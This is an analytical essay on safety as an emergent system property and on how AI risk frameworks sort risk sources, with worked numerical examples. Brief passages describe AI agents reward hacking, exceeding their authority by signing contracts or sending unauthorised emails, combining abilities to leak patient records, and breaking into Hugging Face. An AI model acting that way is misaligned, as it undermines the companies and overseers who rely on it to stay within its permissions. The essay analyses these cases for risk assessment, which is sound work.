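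Leveson supports her view with her experience of hundreds of accident reports, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. She writes that in virtually every case, someone had calculated the risks beforehand and concluded that the accident would not happen. Suppose engineers correctly estimate that each of 10,000 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident during its lifetime. About ten plants will have one, and someone who reads only those ten accident reports will find a reassuring calculation in every case, even though all 10,000 calculations were right.

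Her other criticism of these calculations does not have this problem. She says most of them cover only random hardware failures and assume that the failures are independent. They therefore leave out software and human decisions, and a record of plants running without accidents does not change that.

She also writes that none of the software accidents she has seen came from programmers wrongly implementing correct, complete and safe requirements. This may be less true of learned systems. The requirement that a car must recognise pedestrians is a good one, but Uber's car failed to meet it. A developer who follows Leveson's advice to concentrate on requirements still has to check whether the network meets them.

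### How engineers divide the work

Different teams and companies build the parts of a car or a robot, and each needs to know what its own part must do. An engineer who takes the emergent view too literally could not give a supplier a task, because every part would depend on every other.

Designers can make a system easier to analyse piece by piece by limiting how its parts interact. Dulac and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with strictly controlled handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

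Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman looked for a more formal method. Their 2008 paper, *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies for Elaborating System Safety*, sets out a way to turn a system's safety goals into subgoals that individual components can meet. Their 2009 paper, *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, defines emergent and composable behaviour mathematically and identifies special cases in which engineers can at least partly split an emergent safety goal into subgoals.

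The robot arm shows what a partial split can look like. Suppose the safety goal, G, is that the arm has stopped before anyone comes within its reach. The camera watches a zone that extends one metre beyond that reach. The engineer sets three subgoals:

- g₁: the camera reports a person within 0.1 seconds of their entering the zone.
- g₂: the controller orders a stop within another 0.1 seconds.
- g₃: the brake stops the arm within another 0.3 seconds.

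If every part meets its subgoal, the arm stops within half a second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so G holds with 20 centimetres to spare. But someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres and reaches the arm while it is still moving, so it may hit them even though all three parts met their subgoals.

The subgoals guarantee the safety goal only with an assumption about the surroundings:

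g₁ and g₂ and g₃ and (nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second) ⇒ G.

No supplier can guarantee that assumption. The factory has to either enforce it, perhaps with a barrier that forces people to slow down, or make the zone deeper to allow for runners.

Black and Koopman tested their method on a semi-autonomous vehicle. They derived safety goals for its main subsystems, then monitored both the system's goals and the subsystems' goals while the vehicle ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system's goals but missed others, so the subgoals, as in the runner example, did not fully add up to the original goals. Monitoring at both levels also revealed safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed.

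An alarm about one part can also be a false alarm for the whole system. If the arm's brake takes 0.35 seconds but the camera takes only 0.02, the arm still stops in time even though the brake missed its target. Engineers may still want to know about the slow brake, because the camera may take its full 0.1 seconds next time.

The subsystem monitors detected some problems but not all, which suggests that safety depends on the behaviour of the parts but is more than the sum of that behaviour. This result comes from a single vehicle, so it does not show how much a similar split would miss elsewhere.

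### Does "emergent" explain anything?

Critics complain that people use the word "emergence" too loosely. Christen and Franklin, in *The Concept of Emergence in Complexity Science*, write that some researchers define emergence only vaguely or by example, and that the concepts in the literature conflict. Safety researchers also disagree about what emergence is, and they rarely explain how the idea should change an analysis or a design.

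Under one common definition, a property is emergent if the whole has it and none of the parts do. Chalmers points out that file cabinets and decks of cards would then have plenty of emergent properties. Safety is emergent in this sense, but an engineer learns very little from knowing that.

The idea can also lead to exaggeration. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from the certification company DNV, says that components do not possess the property "safety". But a camera with a faulty power supply can shock whoever installs it, wherever they install it. Leveson makes a similar point about valves, whose sharp edges can cut the people who handle them, but she argues that such hazards usually matter much less than those that arise in the whole system.

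More seriously, the word can serve as an excuse. After an accident, a manufacturer might say that the danger "emerged" from a complex system and that nobody could have predicted it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* quotes a related complaint from Joshua Epstein, who rejected one view of emergence as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between a system and its parts.

The excuse often fails because the derivation is short. Anyone who knew the arm's stopping time and how fast people run could have predicted the collision with the runner by multiplying the two. Rushby gives a less mysterious explanation in *Emergent Misbehavior*. Engineers may verify every component and confirm that the whole design has properties P, Q and R, but the system may still fail in use because of some property S that nobody thought about. On this account the cause is ignorance, which engineers can often reduce.

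Simulation can help if safety is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but it cannot fill the gaps in engineers' knowledge of the system. A player of the Game of Life knows every rule and the state of every cell, whereas a factory's engineers do not know every rule that governs workers' behavior or everything that might happen in the factory. Leveson therefore warns that simulation shows only that designers have dealt with the situations they thought of.

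A claim that safety is emergent is most useful when it names the interaction that creates the danger, because a factory can't act on the general claim alone. If the factory knows that a robot arm can hit someone who runs, because the arm takes half a second to stop, it can slow people down, watch a wider area or buy a faster brake. For interactions that nobody has foreseen, the factory has to rely more on workers who notice when something looks wrong and are free to stop the machine.

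### AI models and the systems around them

Dobbe applies Leveson's approach to AI. He argues that developers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone, because harm also depends on the people who use it, the people it affects and the institutions around it.

One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can measure and correct bias in its outputs. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the developers may then train the next version on those arrests.

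Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more often. Each week the software sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded arrests, and the patrols make 10 arrests there. After ten weeks the first neighbourhood has 160 recorded arrests and the second still has 40. The first neighbourhood's share has risen from 60% to 80%, although people there commit no more crimes than before. The software has also correctly predicted each week where the police would make arrests, so someone who knew only its accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

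Dobbe also discusses a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify such a truck and could not do so. It also found that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the maker should either ensure that the car can detect predictable situations like this one, or restrict the system to places where its mistakes cannot create a hazard. The restriction could make the car safer without improving its vision.

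Dobbe's broadest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a system that classified people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes. He argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family. They could then have required a proper way to challenge the system's results. Most of this harm falls outside Guide 51's definition, so the example shows that Leveson's method can work with a broader definition of harm, but not that the broader definition is right.

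Interactions between AI agents raise the same problem in a purely technical form. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, claims to prove that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither could reach it alone. Suppose one hospital agent can read patients' records but cannot send anything outside, and another can send emails but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if the first passes its notes to the second, the second can email them outside the hospital.

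This happens because the leak requires two abilities at once. If every step required only one ability, any route to the forbidden goal would begin with something that one of the agents could already do, and that agent could follow the route alone. Spera finds that the problem cannot arise in models where each step leads from a single ability to another. The work is a preprint from an author at a company, and its main result depends on an exact list of what each agent can do, which developers of general-purpose agents rarely have.

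With such a list, engineers could find the leak by checking the agents together. They would need to check many combinations, since 20 agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The danger is emergent in Leveson's sense, but a computer could derive it.

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model's safety cannot be judged from the model alone. Someone who asks a chatbot for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a criminal. The danger may come from a link that the criminal adds later, which the model has no access to. They argued that defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model, for example in the filters that scan incoming email.

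Their argument shows that nobody can calculate the amount of harm from the model alone. But some properties of a model still matter in most contexts. Suppose criminals send a model 1,000 requests a month, it helps with 500 of them, and one in 100 of its answers leads to a successful attack. The expected number of attacks is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5.

If the developer trains the model to help with only 10 of the requests, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.1. Suppose everyone has better email filters, so that only one answer in 1,000 leads to an attack. The expected number is then 0.5 without the training and 0.01 with it. The filters change how much harm the model does, but the training reduces that harm by a factor of 50 in both cases.

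The factor would be smaller if the criminals reworded their requests or switched to another model. Refusals also do little to stop emails like the marketer's, because the model cannot distinguish the requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent is much less dangerous than one that did, wherever it is used. If a company then connects the model to a search engine, it may find the missing instructions. A test of the original model would not cover that risk, so the company has to test the model and search engine together.

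A developer can therefore reasonably require a model to refuse certain requests or lack certain knowledge, as long as nobody treats passing tests of these requirements as proof that every service built on the model is safe. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, also starts from the principle that safety is a property of the whole system. Written by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI institute, it applies Leveson's approach to losing control of AI.

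### Requiring an emergent property

People can still make safety a basic requirement. Poh notes in *A Systems-Theoretic Framework For Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* that people increasingly expect complex systems to have emergent properties such as safety and security. Leveson wants designers to write safety constraints alongside a system's other goals.

As a comparison, suppose a city requires that a full theatre can empty within three minutes in a fire. The evacuation time is a property of the whole theatre, because it depends on the doors, the stairs, the seating and how the crowd behaves, and architects may have to simulate it. The city can still refuse to let the theatre open if people take too long to get out. The architects can set a minimum width for each door, but if the owner later puts a bar in the foyer, the theatre may no longer meet the requirement, even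 though every door is still wide enough.

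## How the choice changes the list of AI risk sources

Someone who requires an AI system to be safe still has to tell assessors what to examine. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* lists eight risk sources specific to AI. It leaves safety out because Steimers and Schneider expected it to follow from reliability and robustness. Other frameworks treat safety differently and list different sources, so the same danger can be missing from one list and appear twice in another.

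### The eight risk sources

Steimers and Schneider based their outline on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which said trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They set legal questions aside because they were interested in technical risks and measures. That left two groups of risk sources, ethical ones and those that affect reliability and robustness.

| Group | Risk source | Example |
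|---|---|---|
| Ethical aspects | Fairness | An online marketplace's pricing program puts some sellers at a disadvantage |
| Ethical aspects | Privacy | An attacker extracts personal data from a trained model |
| Ethical aspects | Degree of automation and control | A human supervisor reacts too slowly to a problem |
| Reliability and robustness | Complexity of the task and environment | A new sensor or a change of season makes a model less accurate |
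| Reliability and robustness | Transparency and explainability | Developers cannot work out why a network made a mistake |
| Reliability and robustness | Security | Stickers on a traffic sign make a model misread it |
| Reliability and robustness | System hardware | A memory error changes a result |
| Reliability and robustness | Technological maturity | A new method has weaknesses that nobody has found yet |

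Steimers and Schneider used "complexity" broadly, to cover poor training data, changes in a system's surroundings and the reuse of a model somewhere new. They also included reward hacking, which happens when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In their example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people starts following them with its sensors, because this guarantees detections, and may miss something critical elsewhere. They suggested having an independent system check whether the first one has earned its reward.

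A technology's maturity can affect risk in both directions. A new technology may have undiscovered weaknesses, while people who use an old one may stop paying attention to its risks.

Steimers and Schneider's list has no entry for safety, but the risk management process they built around it covers it. The first step of that process is to decide how much risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, the benefits, the costs and whether people take the risk voluntarily. They gave the example of nuclear power in Germany, which politicians judged differently depending on whether they gave more weight to its benefits or its possible damage. An assessor who follows the whole process therefore sets a limit on harm before analysing any risk source. The missing entry is a more serious problem for someone who uses only the eight entries, because they include no such limit.

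### Risk sources that fit both groups

Steimers and Schneider list the degree of automation among the ethical aspects, although they write that highly automated systems can pose risks to reliability and safety. They put it there because more automation usually leaves people with less control, and because EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

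But much of what they wrote about automation concerns accidents. They discussed self-driving vehicles, aviation and nuclear power plants, where operators need to understand the controls. They recommended a "critic", either a second safety device or a person, to check a system's decisions. They warned that adding a person does not automatically reduce risk, because people may react slowly or misunderstand the situation. They also pointed out that a system that keeps learning in use can drift from its specification, which is a reliability problem by their own definition.

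This creates a difficulty for the claim that safety results from reliability and robustness. If the claim is true, everything that affects safety should do so through those two properties, so automation would belong at least partly in the second group.

Moving the entry might not solve the problem. Suppose a factory cart's camera misses one person in 1,000, and a supervisor notices 90% of these misses in time to stop the cart. The cart then hits one person in 10,000. If the supervisor has to watch ten carts and notices only half of the misses, each cart hits one person in 2,000. The risk per cart is five times as high, although the carts and their cameras are as reliable as before.

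A defender of Steimers and Schneider could reasonably count the supervisor as part of the system and say that the whole system has become less reliable. But the assessor then has to examine how many carts one person watches, a question that is listed under the ethical aspects.

Fairness also fits both groups. Steimers and Schneider acknowledged that measures to make a system fair can also make it more robust. They still put fairness under ethical aspects because they thought an assessor would mainly face an ethical question, and that only the measures overlapped with those for robustness.

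The overlap can go further than that. Suppose the cart's developer used very few training pictures of wheelchair users, and the camera misses 5% of them but only 0.1% of people who walk. If 100 of every 10,000 people the cart encounters use wheelchairs, the camera would miss about 5 of them and 10 of the 9,900 who walk. Wheelchair users would be 1% of the people encountered but a third of those missed. Because the cart could run over people its camera misses, this discrimination would be a safety problem as well as an ethical one.

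Transparency has the opposite problem. It is in the technical group, but Steimers and Schneider wrote that systems with little transparency can pose risks to fairness and accountability. Their groups are reasonable for sorting sources by main concern, but less useful for deciding which sources affect safety, because an assessor who looked only at the technical group would miss some that do.

### The check against fatal accidents

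Steimers and Schneider finished by comparing their list with fatal accidents, citing press reports of Uber's crash in Tempe and a Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, in April 2021. The headline they cited for the Texas crash described the car as "driverless". Shepardson and Jin wrote for Reuters that local police had believed nobody was in the driver's seat, which raised questions about Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

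According to NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, the car travelled about 550 feet from its driver's home, left the road at a bend and hit a storm drain, a manhole and two trees. A fire started in the damaged battery, and both people in the car died.

Investigators soon found evidence against the first account. Tesla's Autopilot requires both cruise control and a steering function called Autosteer. In a preliminary report in May, the NTSB (2021) said that its testers could switch on cruise control at the crash site, but not Autosteer. In an October update, the NTSB (2021) added that someone had been in the driver's seat and that the car had reached 67 miles per hour in the five seconds before the crash.

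In its final report, released in February 2023, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot could not have worked there because the street had no lane lines, and that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact (Fortune, 2023). The investigators found no evidence that he had used Autopilot at any time while he owned the car. They gave the probable cause as speeding, alcohol and his failure to control the car (Shepardson and Jin).

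The Texas crash is therefore no evidence either way on whether the list covers the causes of AI accidents. Steimers and Schneider could not have known the final result when they published in March 2022, but the NTSB had already released both preliminary findings when they submitted the paper that January.

Uber's crash is a better test of the list, which covers it fairly well. The complexity heading could cover the software's trouble with a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and the automation heading could cover the operator's failure to watch the road. But automation is in the ethical group, so an assessor using only the technical group would have missed the operator's failure, which the NTSB named as the probable cause.

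Steimers and Schneider said the comparison revealed one missing source, hardware. They cited a 2016 article about another Tesla crash, near Williston, as evidence that hardware had contributed to accidents. In that crash, Autopilot could not identify a crossing truck. If the camera and radar worked as designed, the problem was closer to complexity than to most of the faults they discussed under hardware, such as short circuits and memory errors. The crash supports adding hardware to the list only if a poor choice of sensors counts as a hardware weakness.

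There are better reasons to include hardware. Steimers and Schneider noted that AI models often move more data and do more arithmetic than conventional programs, so hardware faults have more chances to cause a failure. They also cited research suggesting that redundancy within AI models suppresses some of these errors, although nobody can reliably predict how many.

Even with better accident reports, the check would have had another weakness, because Steimers and Schneider already knew what had gone wrong and some entries on their list are very broad. Someone who knows that a car misclassified a pedestrian can easily put this under "complexity of the task and environment". It would be more informative to give assessors the list and the design documents from before a crash, without telling them what happened, and see whether they find the danger.

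They also chose only fatal accidents involving cars. A comparison with cases of criminals using AI would probably have revealed another missing source.

### Four other ways to sort the risks

ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 international standard for managing AI risk, instead lists safety among the objectives an organisation may have for an AI system, along with others such as robustness, security and fairness. It lists risk sources separately, including the complexity of the environment, the level of automation, a lack of transparency, problems with machine learning, hardware problems and the readiness of the technology.

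This list of sources is very similar to the one by Steimers and Schneider, who drew on work from the same standards committee. They also cited a draft of the standard, but thought it did not apply to safety-related systems. The main difference is that an assessor who uses ISO/IEC 23894 can ask how each source might affect safety.

ISO/IEC 23894 has no separate risk source for misuse. Leone de Castris compared that standard with three other frameworks and combined their risks into two layers. The technical layer contains problems with data, models, hardware and software, including a lack of reliability and robustness. The application layer concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, and includes misuse, human oversight and what the system can do. He pointed out that a human supervisor's limited skill or attention can itself be a source of risk.

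In the AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues sort risks into seven domains and divide the system safety domain into six subdomains. One subdomain covers AI systems that lack ability or robustness. Others cover systems that pursue the wrong goals, systems with dangerous capabilities, and interactions between several systems. Misuse is a separate domain, so a reader who looked only under safety would miss many of the ways criminals can use AI.

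According to *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository now contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. When Slattery and colleagues analysed an earlier version with 1,612 risks, the subdomain for a lack of ability or robustness had the largest share of them, at 9%. This share reflects how often people list such problems, not how often the problems cause harm.

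Steimers and Schneider's paper was one of four key papers that Slattery and colleagues used to check whether their search was finding relevant work. They matched it to 6 of their 24 subdomains, slightly below the average of 8. Although Steimers and Schneider's list has no entry for safety, three of the six subdomains are in the safety domain: the wrong goals, a lack of ability or robustness, and a lack of transparency.

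Combining lists can also change what an entry means. Slattery and colleagues matched Steimers and Schneider's paper to a subdomain about competition between AI developers. They cited it when explaining that companies might release immature systems to stay ahead, and that the risks of such systems are hard to identify. Steimers and Schneider did warn about immature technology, but they were not writing about competition.

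The repository's classification of the 2022 paper leaves out the domains of misinformation, misuse, and human–computer interaction. Human–computer interaction is a more surprising omission than misuse, because it includes the loss of human autonomy, and Steimers and Schneider discussed how automation reduces people's control.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. It puts reliability problems under malfunctions, alongside loss of control. The word "safety" in its title covers all of these risks, so unreliability is one of several problems within safety.

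The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The chapter sorts risk sources mainly into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as through access to tools). It lists a lack of reliability as a propensity.

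Suppose a company uses an AI agent for 10,000 tasks, and in one task out of 1,000 the agent tries to send an email without permission. If it has access to an email account, the expected number of unauthorised emails is about 10. If it has no access, the expected number is zero, although the agent is just as prone to overstep. An assessor who examined only reliability might try to lower the rate and never consider removing the access.

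### Three cases in five frameworks

Three cases show what these differences mean in practice. In the first, a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian and hits her. In the second, a chatbot gives an attacker accurate help breaking into a hospital's computers. In the third, a company asks an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent also signs a contract.

| Framework | The car misses a pedestrian | The chatbot helps an attacker | The agent signs a contract |
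|---|---|---|---|
| *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* | Complexity, or hardware if a part failed | No entry, unless the attacker tricked the model | Automation, and complexity if the cause was reward hacking |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Complexity or machine learning as a source, with safety as the objective | Safety and security as objectives, but no separate source | Level of automation, and possibly machine learning |
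| Slattery and colleagues | Lack of ability or robustness | Misuse and dangerous capabilities | Wrong goals, or a lack of ability or robustness |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | A reliability problem, if a general-purpose model drives the car | Malicious use | A malfunction, through either unreliability or loss of control |
| EU Code of Practice | Unreliability as a propensity, but only for the most advanced general-purpose models | Capabilities, and affordances if easy access contributed | Propensities and affordances |

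A car's failure to detect a pedestrian is easy to classify in any framework that covers ordinary cars. The International AI Safety Report and the EU Code do not cover most cars, because a car's pedestrian detector is usually a specialised model. Other laws and standards deal with vehicles, so this is not a fault in either document. But a carmaker that used only one of these documents would have no entry for a missed pedestrian, which is one of the worst failures its product can have.

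The chatbot's help has no obvious place in Steimers and Schneider's list. The security entry is about attacks on the AI system itself. It would cover an attacker who used a specially written prompt to get past the model's refusals, but not one who got the same code by claiming to work for the hospital, even though the damage could be identical.

The chatbot's help fits into two categories in the repository. Slattery and colleagues put cyberattacks under misuse and offensive computer skills under dangerous capabilities. They explained that malicious people can use these capabilities, and that an AI system could also use them to pursue its own goals. Listing both makes sense because a company can respond to misuse by checking its users and to a dangerous capability by changing the model.

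The agent that signs a contract could go in two places in most of the frameworks, because people can disagree about what went wrong. It may have misunderstood its instructions, which would be a reliability problem, or it may have understood them but signed anyway because its training had rewarded completed purchases, which would be a problem with its goals. The company may not be able to tell which happened from a single contract. The same question applies to OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face, and because so many took part, the incident would also fit the repository's subdomain for interacting systems.

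These differences affect incident statistics. Suppose a regulator records 100 incidents: 50 in which a system missed a pedestrian, 30 in which a system helped an attacker who used no tricks, and 20 in which an agent exceeded its authority. Under Steimers and Schneider's list, each pedestrian case gets one entry, the attacker cases get none, and each agent case could get two, for a total of 90. Under the repository's subdomains, each attacker case could also get two entries, for a total of 150. Missed pedestrians would make up 56% of the entries under Steimers and Schneider's list and 33% under the repository's subdomains.

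The regulator could avoid this by counting each incident once and separately recording every cause investigators found. An incident that matched no listed cause would then still be counted, and it would reveal a gap in the list.

### Who would deal with each case

A company that divides its safety work by risk source has to assign someone to each entry. For the car, the software developers could take complexity and the suppliers hardware. The degree of automation is harder to assign. If the company gives ethical entries to its lawyers and technical entries to its engineers, the lawyers may end up responsible for how quickly a human operator can take over. They could easily approve a rule that an operator must be present without asking whether she would have enough time to brake.

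If the company worked only from Steimers and Schneider's list, nobody would be responsible for addressing the help the chatbot gives attackers. The EU Code gives this responsibility to the model's provider, because the provider has to examine what the model can do. But the provider may not know that a hospital is using old software with well-known weaknesses, and the hospital has to fix those itself.

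Slattery and colleagues also classified each risk in the repository by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. They attributed 39% of the risks to humans and 41% to AI systems, with the rest unclear.

By their definitions, the missed pedestrian is an unintentional risk caused by AI, and the attack on the hospital is an intentional risk caused by a human. The unauthorised contract is harder to classify. They count a risk as intentional if it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If the agent signed the contract to complete a purchase, the risk would be intentional and caused by AI, even though no person wanted the contract.

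These categories do not determine who is to blame. The hospital's attacker is a human who acted on purpose, but the chatbot's developer may still have been able to do something about it. Likewise, calling the contract a risk caused by AI does not excuse the company that gave the agent the power to sign. Slattery and colleagues note that it can be hard to determine who is liable when an AI system fails, because existing legal principles assume human actors whose intentions and actions others can identify.

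Preventing unauthorised contracts requires at least two organisations. The model's developer can reduce how often the agent oversteps, and the company that uses the agent can limit what it can sign. If "reliability" is the only risk source listed, the company might reasonably assume that prevention is the developer's job. The EU Code's distinction between propensities and affordances makes it clearer that both need checking. But the Code applies to the model's provider, so the company still has to decide who will check the agent's permissions.

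### Does a list for machine safety have to cover misuse?

The best defence of Steimers and Schneider is that they wrote for people who prevent accidents at work. A robot arm does not answer questions about hospital computers, and an assessor who had to consider every crime someone might commit with AI would have less time to check whether the arm stops when it should. The wider risk assessment already covers foreseeable misuse.

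The date also matters because they published the list in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people in their field were thinking about image classifiers. They said they could not claim the list was permanently complete, since new methods or accidents might reveal new risk sources.

However, they did not limit the list to machine safety. They called it "a comprehensive collection of the relevant sources of risk for AI systems". It includes fairness and privacy, and they discussed discrimination against companies in online marketplaces. Since the list covers problems such as unfair prices, a focus on factories cannot explain why it leaves out misuse.

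They also wrote that people often misuse AI systems in areas that affect health, and blamed this on a lack of knowledge about what the technology can realistically do. They cited a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI as well. Since they knew about misuse, they seem to have treated it as something people do with a system, to consider elsewhere in the assessment, and not as a source of risk in the system itself.

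Risk assessment handles some kinds of misuse better than others. In machine safety, foreseeable misuse usually means predictable behaviour, such as reaching past a robot arm to save time, which an assessor can find by watching people work. It is much harder to foresee what people will ask a general-purpose model to do, and an assessor who is used to machines may not consider it unless reminded.

Factories can also use general-purpose models, which makes the two kinds of system harder to separate. Suppose a worker wants to clear jams faster and asks a chatbot for code that switches off the arm's camera. The code works correctly, but the worker forgets to switch the camera back on, and the arm breaks a colleague's wrist. Steimers and Schneider wanted to prevent this kind of workplace accident. Their list includes attacks on the arm's AI, but not correct help from another AI system.

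Adding capabilities to the list would fill part of this gap. An assessor would ask what the chatbot can do and who can use it, and might find that it can rewrite the safety controls at any employee's request. The factory could then require a second person to approve such changes before they take effect.

The same question is useful for a machine without a chatbot. Leone de Castris lists capabilities as a source of risk and gives the example of an AI system that can move a mechanical arm in an open environment. An arm strong enough to break a wrist is more dangerous than a weaker one, however reliable its camera is. An assessor who asked what the arm can do might suggest limiting its force, which would protect people even when the camera failed to detect them.
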